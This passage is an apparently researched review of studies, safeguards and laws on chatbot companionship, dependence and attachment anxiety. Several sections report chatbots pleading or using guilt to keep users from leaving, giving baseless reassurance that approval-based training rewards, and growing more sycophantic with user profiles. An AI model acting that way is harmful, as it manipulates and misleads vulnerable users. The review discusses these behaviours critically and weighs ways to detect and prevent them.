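Research on addiction distinguishes liking something from wanting more of it, and Kirk and colleagues argue that the two diverged here. They counted people who liked their chatbot less over time but felt sadder each week when the conversations ended. About 23% fit this pattern. Based on the odds ratio, it occurred in roughly 25% of people with warm versions and 21% of those with cold ones, or one extra case for every 23 people. The difference was larger, at one extra case for every 11, between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version and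 those who discussed politics with a cold one. The researchers call the pattern a signal of dependency, but they counted only whether each trend went up or down, so someone whose sadness rose from 10 to 12 while their liking fell from 80 to 79 would qualify.

The trial also tested participants' behavior. At the end, the researchers told them that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. About 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more separation distress than those who left. But people with warm versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, partly because many people with the coldest version also said goodbye.

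### Why the first conversation misleads

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. The warm versions then lost 0.17 points per session while the cold ones gained 0.19, so after $t$ sessions the gap was about

$$11 - 0.36(t - 1)$$

By the twentieth session it had shrunk to about 4 points. Novelty explains part of this, but people also grew to like the cold versions more, which first impressions can't show.

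Suppose a developer will accept the loss of accuracy that comes with warmth only if warmth adds at least 6 points of appeal. The developer would choose the warm version after one session but the cold one from the fifteenth session on. Preference training usually relies on early judgments. Kirk and colleagues conclude that it therefore overestimates lasting approval of warmth, though first ratings correctly predicted which version people would prefer on average a month later.

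A developer who knew all this might still choose the warm version. Participants were paid to keep using a cold chatbot until they got used to it, but customers can switch to a warmer competitor on the first day.

### No benefit to health

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questions about depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social ties. Warm and cold versions had practically the same effect on emotional health, with a difference of 0.00 standard deviations (95% CI: −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health was 0.04 and not significant. Warm versions put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

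People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that they may have missed out on a benefit rather than been harmed, because their emotional health was about the same as that of people in the second trial, who had talked to a chatbot only once, while the policy group's was better. This comparison between trials is weaker than the others because people were not assigned to one trial or the other at random.

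The result also concerns emotional conversations that people were assigned to have. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial in which some people got personal prompts for talking to ChatGPT and others could discuss anything. Emotional support made up 43% of conversations in the first group but only 10% in the second. As its title indicates, whether such support helps depends partly on whether people choose it. Someone who turns to a chatbot because her boyfriend has gone quiet may therefore react differently from someone assigned to discuss her relationships.

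### What memory did

A chatbot that remembers people might create more attachment than one that starts fresh every day. In the month-long trial, GPT-4o summarized each conversation, including facts about the user, preferences, emotions and advice already given, and Llama received the summaries with an instruction to use them. People rated chatbots with memory 83.6 out of 100 for seeming to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33.0 for those without it.

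Memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional or social health. It moved people 3.0 points toward seeing the chatbot as a friend instead of a tool, and made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious. Warmth had much larger effects on both ratings, 14.5 and 11.0 points. Kirk and colleagues say that memory improved some aspects of the relationship but had mostly null effects, and they do not list separation distress among the things it increased. Memory may have had small effects partly because warm chatbots seemed to remember people even when they could not. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated its memory 13.2 points higher than those with a cold one.

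These results count against the claim that remembering personal facts is enough to make people attached within a month. They are weaker evidence about personalization in general, because the steering vector kept each chatbot's warmth nearly constant. If the notes recorded that a woman feared her boyfriend would leave, Llama could mention him, but it could not become much warmer toward her than toward anyone else. The trial therefore did not test whether adapting to users' insecurities makes them attached. A commercial chatbot might become warmer toward such a user, and memory profiles made several models more sycophantic in the tests by Jain and colleagues.

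### Nine ways of using ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the other trial, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked Americans to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

Each person used a chatbot that communicated by text, in a formal voice or in an expressive voice. Each person also either talked about any topic or was given personal or impersonal prompts, which made nine conditions in all. People given personal prompts might ask for help reflecting on what they were grateful for, while those given impersonal prompts might ask for ways to reduce household waste.

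The differences between conditions were tiny. For the same amount of daily use, people who used a voice version scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower on a four-point loneliness scale than people who typed, and 0.07 to 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence. People given personal prompts were 0.03 points lonelier at the end than those who could discuss anything, but 0.06 points less dependent.

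Even these differences are doubtful. The main regressions in the paper's March 2025 version seem to include each person five times, once for each survey. They have 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, but 981 people would allow only 972. Counting people five times makes estimates look more than twice as precise as they are. In another analysis, which accounts for repeated answers from the same person, Fang and colleagues found no significant differences between modes or topics.

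### People who talked longer

The links with daily use held up better. People used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, with a range from 1 minute to almost 28. The table shows how outcomes differed for people whose daily use was one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for their starting scores. The last column comes from the analysis that covers all the weeks, not just the last, and accounts for each person's repeated answers.

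| Outcome | Scale | At the end | Across all weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | +0.034 | +0.03 |
| Contact and closeness with people | 0–5 | −0.054 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1–5 | +0.106 | +0.03 |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | +0.040 | +0.02 |

Heavier users fared slightly worse on every measure. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. A breakup in the second week, for example, could make a woman both talk to ChatGPT for longer and feel lonelier by the fourth week. Adjusting for her loneliness at the start of the trial would not remove that effect, because the breakup came later. To find out whether long conversations make people lonelier, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to five minutes a day and others to 20.

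Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial also cannot show whether using it is better or worse than not using it. Average loneliness fell by about 0.02 points a week, but contact with other people fell too. The researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. They could have removed such influences by subtracting the changes in a group that went without a chatbot over the same weeks.

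### An attachment score that mixes opposites

Unlike Kirk's team, Fang and colleagues gave participants an attachment questionnaire. They shortened the Adult Attachment Scale to nine statements, which people rated from 1 to 5. In an exploratory analysis, people with higher scores were lonelier at the end, after adjusting for their loneliness at the start. The coefficient was 0.11 (standard error 0.03). If it is in raw scale points, people who scored one point higher on attachment were, on average, 0.11 points lonelier on the four-point loneliness scale.

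A high score does not mean high attachment anxiety, however. Three of the nine statements measure comfort with closeness, three measure confidence that other people will be there, and three measure worry about being abandoned or unloved. Fang and colleagues combined them into a "general measure of tendency towards attachment to others". In a plain average, a secure person and an anxious one can get the same score:

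| Person | Closeness | Confidence in others | Worry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.67 |
| Anxious | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3.67 |

The link with loneliness could therefore come from people who worry, people who like closeness, or both. Separate results for the three worry statements would help settle this, but the paper reports only the combined score.

The attachment score was not significantly linked to emotional dependence (0.04, standard error 0.04), problematic use (0.03, standard error 0.02) or contact with other people. The same analysis produced 188 coefficients, so about nine might have looked significant by chance. The loneliness result is stronger than most chance findings would be, but it still needs replication.

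Two other measures are relevant to attachment anxiety. Neuroticism, or proneness to worry, was not related to any of the four outcomes. People who reported more emotional pain when relationships get worse had slightly more problematic use (0.04), but they were not significantly lonelier or more dependent.

### Trials that included people without a chatbot

Several smaller or more specialized trials had the comparison group that Fang's trial lacked. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. Four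 weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group said they had kept using it, while 62% of the other group had kept playing word games.

Guingrich and Graziano also grouped people by how vulnerable they were, based on mental health conditions, loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism and social health. The 31 more vulnerable Replika users did not report a greater effect on their social lives than the other 47. This is mildly reassuring, but the groups were small, and a person can be lonely or depressed without fearing abandonment. The researchers cite earlier work in which attachment anxiety was a better predictor than loneliness of seeing technology as humanlike. In their own trial, people who saw Replika as more humanlike said it affected their relationships more, mostly for the better.

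They also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, with 149 people. One group was told to use chatbots for social and emotional conversations, while a comparison group used AI and the internet as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them.

Some chatbots seem to help. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of Flourish, the wellness app that let users leave without pressure in the farewell study. Loneliness fell over the semester in the groups with and without the app, but it fell faster among people who had the app, and they also reported more positive emotions by the end. Texting a person may help more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a trial in which texting a randomly assigned peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. The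 human pairs had met briefly in person first, which may have given them an advantage.

These trials were too short to show what a year of use does. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and linked sustained companionship with lower well-being, partly through less contact with people. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and the study did not randomly assign who kept using the app.

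### Whether anxious users fared worse

Neither team reported whether its chatbots harmed or helped anxiously attached people more than others. Kirk and colleagues describe no measure of attachment style. Fang and colleagues measured it and say they checked whether personal traits changed the effects of the conditions. But for attachment, they report only how a combined score predicted the four outcomes, and that score could not have isolated attachment anxiety. No later month-long trial seems to have reported this comparison either.

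Testing for such a difference requires an interaction, a term that lets the effect of a chatbot depend on the person. For separation distress, it would look like this:

$$\text{sadness} = a + bW + cX + dWX$$

$W$ is 1 for people with a warm chatbot and 0 for those with a cold one, and $X$ is how many standard deviations a person is above average in attachment anxiety. $b$ is the effect of warmth on a person with average attachment anxiety, which corresponds to the 6.04 points in Kirk's trial. $c$ is how much sadder anxious people are than others when the chatbot is cold. $d$ is positive if warmth adds more to anxious people's sadness at parting than to other people's, but it could be negative if steady warmth calms anxious people, as attachment theory also allows.

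Fang's coefficient of 0.11 is like $c$, but for loneliness instead of sadness. It would be positive if people with high scores were going to become lonelier that month whichever chatbot they used. Only $d$ can show that a chatbot affected them differently from people with lower scores.

Estimating $d$ would have taken little extra effort, since six statements from the ECR would have been enough to measure $X$. About 1,600 people in the month-long British trial used a warm or a cold version of the chatbot. If sadness ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, a trial of that size would usually detect a $d$ of about 4, for example if warmth added 6 points of sadness for an average person and 10 for someone one standard deviation higher in attachment anxiety. Kirk and colleagues have published their data, which include participants' initial loneliness, depression and general anxiety. Other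 researchers could already estimate $d$ for those traits, though none is the same as attachment anxiety.

To test what happens when a chatbot adapts to attachment anxiety, researchers would also have to vary the information the chatbot has about users. *Tailored to you* (2026) used a suitable design to study relationship advice. Over five days, people talked to a chatbot with no memory, one with access to their earlier conversations, or one with a summary of their answers to an opening survey. Researchers could add the ECR to the opening survey, give the answers to the chatbot in only one group, and compare how users with attachment anxiety in each group were doing several months later.

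## Safeguards in models and apps

A chatbot that knew a user feared abandonment could also use that knowledge to help her, much as a good partner adapts to an anxious person. Psychologists studying couples have measured which kinds of support precede a fall in anxiety, and their findings suggest how a chatbot could help.

### What helps in couples

Arriaga and colleagues linked feeling reassured to lower anxiety in new parents at the time, but not later. They also asked partners how much reassurance they had given, and those answers were not significantly linked to the other person's anxiety, either then or later. A chatbot's kind words may therefore do little for someone who doesn't believe them.

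*Filling the Void* (Arriaga, Kumashiro and colleagues, 2013), a study of couples, linked feeling that a partner supported one's personal goals to a later decline in anxiety. *Social support is a balancing act* (Jakubiak, Fuentes and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed 326 newlyweds, found that this support predicted a fall in attachment anxiety over the next year only among people who also felt that their partner reassured them. There was some evidence that this pattern was strongest in the most anxious people. A review, *Theoretical Boundary Conditions of Partner Buffering in Romantic Relationships*, offers a possible reason: people have to feel safe before they can grow. A chatbot that encouraged independence but refused all reassurance would therefore leave out something that anxious people seem to need.

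These studies followed people who loved each other and did not assign support at random. Security with a chatbot may also fail to carry over to a partner. Rice, Kumashiro and Arriaga (2020) point out in *Mind the Gap* that a person can be more secure in one relationship than in another. The woman whose boyfriend sent only "ok" could come to feel perfectly safe with her chatbot and still be just as afraid of losing him.

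De Freitas recommends that companion apps keep the features that support secure attachment, including steady availability and empathy. He acknowledges that the weakest part of the case is the evidence that companions give people the confidence to explore and cope alone. In his earlier experiments, talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger, but the relief did not build up over a week of daily use.

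### An answer that doesn't feed the loop

The team that analyzed young adults' ChatGPT logs proposes that chatbots borrow from emotionally focused therapy, which is best known as a treatment for couples. Its therapists help clients notice when a fear of losing someone is driving their behavior, and teach them ways to calm themselves. One is a grounding exercise, a short task such as naming objects in the room, which interrupts rising anxiety. A chatbot can use only part of this therapy, because much of it depends on a partner learning to respond differently, and the partner is not part of the conversation.

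Developers have begun to write similar ideas into tests. *H2HTalk* (2025), a benchmark for emotional companions, includes a "secure attachment" persona that is meant to be emotionally available, keep boundaries, and show support through actions more than promises.

In an invented exchange, the woman asks whether her boyfriend still cares about her. The chatbot replies, "Six hours is a long time to wait when you're worried, but one short message is weak evidence of how he feels." Ten minutes later she pastes in his older, warmer message and asks whether he has changed. The chatbot answers, "I can see why the difference bothers you, but this is the same question as before, and I still can't tell from his messages. I doubt a third answer from me would settle it." She writes, "Just tell me he loves me." The chatbot replies, "I can't know that. Not knowing is hard, but you may be able to get through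 tonight without an answer. You could leave your phone in the kitchen for twenty minutes, or call your sister. Tomorrow I can help you work out what to ask him."

The chatbot first gives her the reassurance that the evidence supports. After that, it stays available but offers no new verdict, and it points her toward things she can do herself. This is closer to the sense of competence that preceded lower anxiety in new parents. If she asks a fourth time, it can say briefly that its answer hasn't changed and that it will still help her while she waits. The script would be wrong if she had said that her boyfriend threatens her, because then her fear would be a reasonable response to danger.

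Nobody seems to have tested replies like these on anxiously attached users. She might find them comforting, or she might open another app.

### Finding overreliance in companion chats

A chatbot can detect three questions in one conversation, but signs of deeper reliance may take weeks to appear. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to identify these signs in real chats and test whether software could detect them. They used conversations that adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated to earlier research. After removing transcripts that were purely role-play, they had 114 from 110 people.

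The researchers drew up two lists from earlier studies. One has 14 behaviors that may indicate emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. The other has 35 harms, such as distress, loss of confidence and conflict with other people. Three to five people labeled each transcript message by message, and a label counted only if a majority chose it. A harm counted only if the chatbot, or the user's relationship with it, had contributed to it, so sadness about a breakup did not count if the user merely told the chatbot about it.

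At least one of the 14 behaviors appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), and an observable harm appeared in 12 (10.5%), so at least 60 of the 72 showed no observable harm. The behaviors appeared in about 10% of users' messages, and five transcripts contained 61% of those messages.

The 63.2% includes behaviors milder than dependence, so it does not mean that nearly two-thirds of these people relied on a chatbot too much. The most common behavior, found in 58 transcripts, was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, such as by asking for a story about its "life as a spy". Behaviors closer to dependence were rarer. People sought comfort from the AI itself in 16 transcripts, and in 13 they let it settle emotional questions, such as whether they were overthinking a relationship.

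The lists of behaviors and harms also overlap. The first includes "emotional dependence" and the second includes "dependency", and unsurprisingly the two often occurred together. Of the 25 times that emotional dependence coincided with a harm, 11 involved dependency. Some harms can also be absent from a transcript, since a user who stops seeing friends may never mention it.

To test automatic detection, the researchers used three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, which they could run without sending intimate chats to another company. The models judged one message at a time, with up to five messages before and after it for context. In each test set, one message in five showed the target behavior. The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect score is 1. They called a detector satisfactory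 if its F1 reached 0.70 for messages with the behavior and the average of its scores for messages with and without the behavior reached 0.80.

For 12 of the 14 behaviors, at least one combination of model and prompt detected the behavior satisfactorily. That is promising for models with no special training, but it probably overstates how well they would do on new users, because the researchers tried many combinations and picked the best for each behavior on the same data. Some behaviors were also very rare. One detector scored perfectly on a behavior that appeared in only seven messages, from four transcripts.

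Both failures involved even rarer behaviors. The models missed all five messages in which users said they no longer needed to talk to others, and the only example of a user compulsively returning to the chatbot. Compulsive return is the behavior most like the woman's repeated questions, and the human labelers agreed on it less than on any other behavior for which the researchers could measure agreement. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether software can recognize a reassurance loop that runs over several days.

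### Why wait for a pattern

Nguyen and colleagues argue that an app should respond to recurring combinations of behaviors rather than to a single one. No single behavior reliably came with harm. They read the 12 transcripts that contained harm, and the behaviors seemed more serious when users were also distressed, deferred to the chatbot's judgment or had little other support.

Waiting for repetition also reduces false alarms. The best detector for emotional dependence had an F1 of 0.78. If it missed real cases as often as it raised false alarms, it would wrongly flag about 5% of other messages. Over 20 messages, a user who showed no dependence would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, but only about a 2% chance of four or more. Someone who showed the behavior in a quarter of her messages would still set off four or more alarms about 83% of the time. These figures hold only if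 the errors are independent, and a person whose writing is unusually affectionate might trigger the same error repeatedly.

The researchers also want the response to fit the pattern:

| Recurring pattern | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| The user keeps letting the chatbot make emotional judgments | Ask for her own view first, or offer several possibilities |
| The user treats the chatbot as her only support | Encourage her to consider other people |
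| The user is often distressed about the chatbot itself | Remind her that its behavior, memory or personality may change |

Telling users that their companion might change could backfire, because someone who fears abandonment may take this as a warning that it is about to leave.

None of these responses has been tested in a trial. Another team, at Carnegie Mellon University, is "trying to find the right moment to intervene", one member told Lindahl (2026) in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*. The team is studying court documents from cases of alleged harm and simulating conversations between chatbots and different kinds of users. It is considering interventions such as warning the user and changing how the chatbot replies.

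### Company rules and tests

OpenAI has published scores for emotional reliance since October 2025, when it reported on a GPT-5 update developed with more than 170 mental health experts. It trained the updated model to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. For the test, OpenAI collected difficult conversations that its earlier models had handled badly. The score is the share of new replies that a language model judges to comply with the company's policy on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT.

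The table combines results from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), which came out about two weeks later.

| Model | October 2025 report | November 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 0.507 | 0.688 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | – | 0.945 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | – | 0.812 |
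| GPT-5.1 Thinking | – | 0.785 |

The October update greatly improved results on these cases. The next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, lost some of that gain, failing 5.5% of the time compared with 1.4% for the version before it. The August model's score differs between the two reports, probably because OpenAI changed the test or the grading, so scores from different reports are hard to compare.

OpenAI also measured how often bad replies occurred among real users. GPT-5.1 Instant again seemed slightly worse than its predecessor, though with low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than its predecessor, with high confidence, despite its lower score in the table. The two methods measure different things because the test conversations, unlike most real ones, are typically very long and already contain bad replies from older models.

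OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a more recent test of emotional reliance that uses adversarial simulated users over extended conversations, which is closer to how reliance develops. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's measures of this kind check only whether a model violated policy, and he saw no improvement on them in GPT-5.5. A cold reply that left a frightened user feeling worse could still pass such a check.

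OpenAI's rules now bar GPT-6 Astra from encouraging "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18, the model should also refuse romantic role-play and avoid presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. ChatGPT encourages teenagers to take breaks during long sessions. In tests with these protections on, GPT-6 Astra scored higher on emotional reliance than GPT-5.6 Sol.

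These rules and tests mostly concern dependence on ChatGPT. A chatbot that told the woman every night that her boyfriend surely loves her could feed her need to ask for reassurance and might still pass, because it would not be asking for her loyalty or discouraging her from seeing friends.

For other companies, the closest measurements come from studies of related behavior. In Weilnhammer's audit, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least worrying behavior with simulated vulnerable users. But Anthropic's researchers found that a preference model trained to favor honest and harmless answers did not reliably score disempowering answers lower. In tests by Jain and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro became much more sycophantic when it had a profile of the user. Character.AI, a companion company, has phased out open-ended chats for minors, but this does not change how its characters talk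 to adults.

### Changing what chatbots learn from

If users' approval teaches a chatbot to give baseless reassurance, a developer could exclude conversations full of reassurance-seeking from that training. This would remove some of the most misleading thumbs-up ratings, but it would not correct a habit the chatbot already has. In Shapira and colleagues' simple model of training, a chatbot that gives baseless reassurance 10% of the time would continue at that rate if training neither rewarded nor penalized it. To lower the rate to about 4%, the developer would have to reward honest answers about as strongly as approval might otherwise have rewarded comforting ones.

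Exclusion could also fail because models generalize. A chatbot might learn from conversations about work or health that worried people like to hear that everything will be fine, and then apply this to relationships. Filtering out harmful conversations did not reliably prevent harm in the simulated therapy experiment. A developer who tried exclusion would still need to compare how the finished model replies to anxious and calm versions of the same message.

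Developers could also collect ratings weeks later, when relief has faded, by asking users whether the conversations helped, whether they have trouble stopping, and how things are going with the people in their lives. The answers would be hard to trace to any one reply, because each user might have received hundreds. People who felt worse might also have quit, leaving mostly satisfied users to answer.

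Random assignment would solve the first problem. The developer could give one group of consenting users a chatbot that answers a repeated question once and another group the usual version, then survey everyone a month later, including those who had stopped using it. About 1,600 people in each group, a small number for a company with millions of users, would usually be enough to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. But the developer would have to decide in advance what counts as a good outcome, because a chatbot that people had become dependent on might score higher if the survey measured only satisfaction.

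### Memory, farewells and visible profiles

Limiting memory would make it harder for a chatbot to adapt to an insecurity. The case is strongest for limiting summaries of a user's personality, because profiles made several models more sycophantic. But memory can also protect people. If the woman repeats Monday's question in a new chat on Tuesday, a chatbot without memory will treat it as new. An app could keep a note that she has already asked about this message and what the answer was, then delete it after a few days, without recording that she is insecure in relationships.

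OpenAI can already combine safety signals across conversations. It describes using this in tests involving self-harm and violence, where the stakes are higher than in most reassurance-seeking. Whether a company should watch for emotional reliance in the same way is a harder question, because it would mean monitoring far more people for much less serious reasons.

Stopping apps from pressuring users who say goodbye is simpler. De Freitas recommends removing guilt appeals, pretended distress and descriptions of physically restraining the user. An app can do this for everyone without knowing who is anxious, and outsiders can check the result. If testers sent 200 goodbyes and got no manipulative replies, they could be fairly confident that the true rate was below about 1.5%. They should include accounts with long histories, because De Freitas predicts that claims of need will work better on more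 attached users. The rule would also have to override character descriptions written by other users, or a jealous character could still plead with the user to stay.

A company could also show users what it has inferred about them. Waseda University calls for transparency in systems that simulate emotional relationships, to prevent manipulation and overdependence. The ChatGPT log study suggests a page where users can see and contest how the system has classified them. This would expose a stored note such as "fears abandonment", but it would miss much of the problem, because a model can learn to comfort people who write anxiously without storing any judgment about them. The page could be blank for a user whom the chatbot treats differently from others.

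The wording would matter too. An anxious user can check a statement like "You have asked about this message four times today," but "You seem anxiously attached" is a guess about her character, and she might spend the evening asking the chatbot whether it is true.

### The costs of protection

A system has to detect attachment insecurity before it can adapt to it to protect people. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this monitoring could become surveillance, especially if a company keeps the results as lasting profiles or uses them to increase engagement. A score that prompts a gentle check-in could also prompt a subscription offer when a user feels most alone. The researchers recommend collecting as little data as possible and giving users control over it. One of the study's supervisors sits on OpenAI's expert council on well-being, and a Google research award paid for part of the work.

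Serious attachment to a chatbot is also rare, so even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the users it flags. According to eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week, or 1,500 in every million. If a detector found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag 1,350 people correctly and almost 10,000 by mistake, so about 12% of its flags would be right.

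Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens next. If a response does $b$ units of good for someone who needs it and $h$ units of harm to someone who doesn't, it is worthwhile on average when the chance that a flagged person needs it is

$$p > \frac{h}{h + b}$$

A friendly question that helps ten times as much when it is warranted as it annoys when it isn't is worth asking if the chance that it is warranted is above 9%. Locking a user out of her account may do as much harm when it is a mistake as good when it is justified, in which case the chance that it is justified would have to be above 50%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude without the formula that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should not justify drastic steps.

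Even a mild response, such as suggesting a breathing exercise, can be patronizing. A woman may ask about the same text message three times because she is drafting a reply to it. Standard advice can also hurt. One user in the donated chats was struggling with self-hatred when her chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist. She answered that she couldn't afford one, and the suggestion seemed to make her feel worse.

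A chatbot can avoid some of this conflict by responding to what users do instead of trying to infer their attachment style. For example, it can answer a question once and, if the user repeats it, point out that it has already answered. This requires only the conversation, can apply to secure and anxious users alike, and creates no profile that could be misused. However, it won't catch users who spread their questions over several apps, or whose dependence shows only in what they have stopped doing offline.

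A sudden change of manner, such as an overnight switch to a formal tone, is risky with any user who fears rejection. Even if the change is meant to protect them, it would feel like the rejection they fear. In another donated chat, a man told his Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it asked for his name. He wrote that he was heartbroken and felt it wasn't listening. A scripted safety message in the middle of an intimate conversation could feel much the same. If a company decides that a companion has been too indulgent, it could announce the new limits in advance and introduce them gradually, keeping the character's warmth and changing only its answers to repeated questions.

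## Laws on companion chatbots and vulnerable users

As of early December 2026, the European Union, China, California and New York all have laws in force that protect some vulnerable chatbot users, but none was written with attachment anxiety in mind. Lawmakers were mostly thinking of children, people at risk of suicide and people with disabilities, so their definitions don't clearly cover, for example, a woman who is anxious because her boyfriend replied only "ok".

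### Two bans in the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans a short list of AI practices. The bans have applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Two of the bans could apply to a companion chatbot that acts clingy. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

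Article 5(1)(b), as worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". This ban also requires distorted behavior and actual or likely significant harm, but it doesn't require a manipulative technique. Neither ban requires the company to have intended the distortion.

Suppose a 30-year-old woman lives in the EU. Most nights, when she says good night to her companion app, it replies, "Please don't leave, I need you!" and she stays for another hour.

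The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities probably doesn't protect an anxiously attached adult. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* define vulnerability broadly, and DLA Piper (2025) quotes them as including emotional susceptibility. But the susceptibility must result from age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Her age doesn't make her vulnerable, and her attachment style probably isn't a disability. EU law generally treats a disability as a long-term impairment that can hinder someone's participation in society, and many healthy people are anxiously attached. A user with a lasting anxiety disorder would have a better case. Under the guidelines, loneliness alone doesn't count as a social situation, because anyone can experience it.

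The manipulation ban fits her case better because it doesn't depend on why she is vulnerable. The plea would be in the chat log, and a companion that pretends to need her is arguably deceiving her. The guidelines also cover systems that learn manipulative techniques in training, for example because those techniques get good ratings, so the company could not escape the ban just by showing that nobody wrote the line.

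A regulator would then have to show that the plea changed what she did. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people sent an average of 0.93 messages after a claim of need and 0.23 after a plain goodbye. The share of messages attributable to the claim is

$$\frac{0.93 - 0.23}{0.93} \approx 0.75$$

This is good evidence about a group, and the ban covers groups as well as individuals. It is weaker evidence about her, since she might have stayed anyway. It also doesn't show that the plea impaired her ability to decide. She may recognize the tactic and stay because she enjoys the chatbot's company.

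Significant harm would probably be the hardest element to prove. One late night on the app is unlikely to qualify. Harm that builds up over months could, but the regulator would have to separate the app's effect from other causes, such as an unreliable partner, and no study has followed anxious users of different chatbots for that long. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report from the European consumer organization BEUC, recommends that the Act explicitly recognize psychological damage from dependence and emotional manipulation, without requiring physical harm.

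The case would be weaker still if the chatbot instead told her every night that her boyfriend surely loves her. The chatbot would have no basis for saying so, but a regulator would need to show that it was using a manipulative or deceptive technique and not just giving a bad answer. The Commission's guidelines are also not binding, so courts could interpret either ban differently.

### Whether an inferred attachment style is health data

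The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a company's guesses about people as well as the facts they provide. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data. Evidence from young adults' ChatGPT logs suggests that an app could infer from a user's messages that she fears abandonment, but not reliably. If an app makes and stores such a guess, the company needs a legal basis. The user can generally ask to see the guess and have it corrected if it is inaccurate.

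The GDPR protects health data more strongly than most other personal data. A company may not process it unless an exception applies, and for a chatbot the most likely exception is the user's explicit consent. The GDPR defines health data as personal data related to a person's physical or mental health that reveals information about their health status. Attachment anxiety is a personality trait, not a diagnosis, so a label such as "anxiously attached" may by itself fall outside this definition.

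The Court has read the protected categories broadly, however. In 2022 it held that data from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation counted as sensitive, even though the data did not state it. In 2024 it held that customers' online orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data, even when the medicines needed no prescription and might have been for someone else. By that reasoning, the context of an attachment label could matter more than the label itself:

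| Stored note | Likely status |
|---|---|
| "Prefers a warm tone" | Ordinary personal data |
| "Fears her boyfriend will leave" | Uncertain, probably ordinary on its own |
| "Fears abandonment, panics at night, may have an anxiety disorder" | Probably health data |

The third note could count even if the guess is wrong. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court said the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. No court seems to have ruled on attachment style.

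These rules also apply to a company that wants to detect anxious users in order to protect them. The company could need explicit consent to keep a risk score, but it has less to justify if its chatbot only detects a repeated question within one conversation. If a model comforts anxious users without storing a label, they have no recorded guess to inspect or correct, though the company is still processing their messages.

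### What California, New York and China require

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. A general-purpose chatbot that also talks with users about breakups could therefore be covered.

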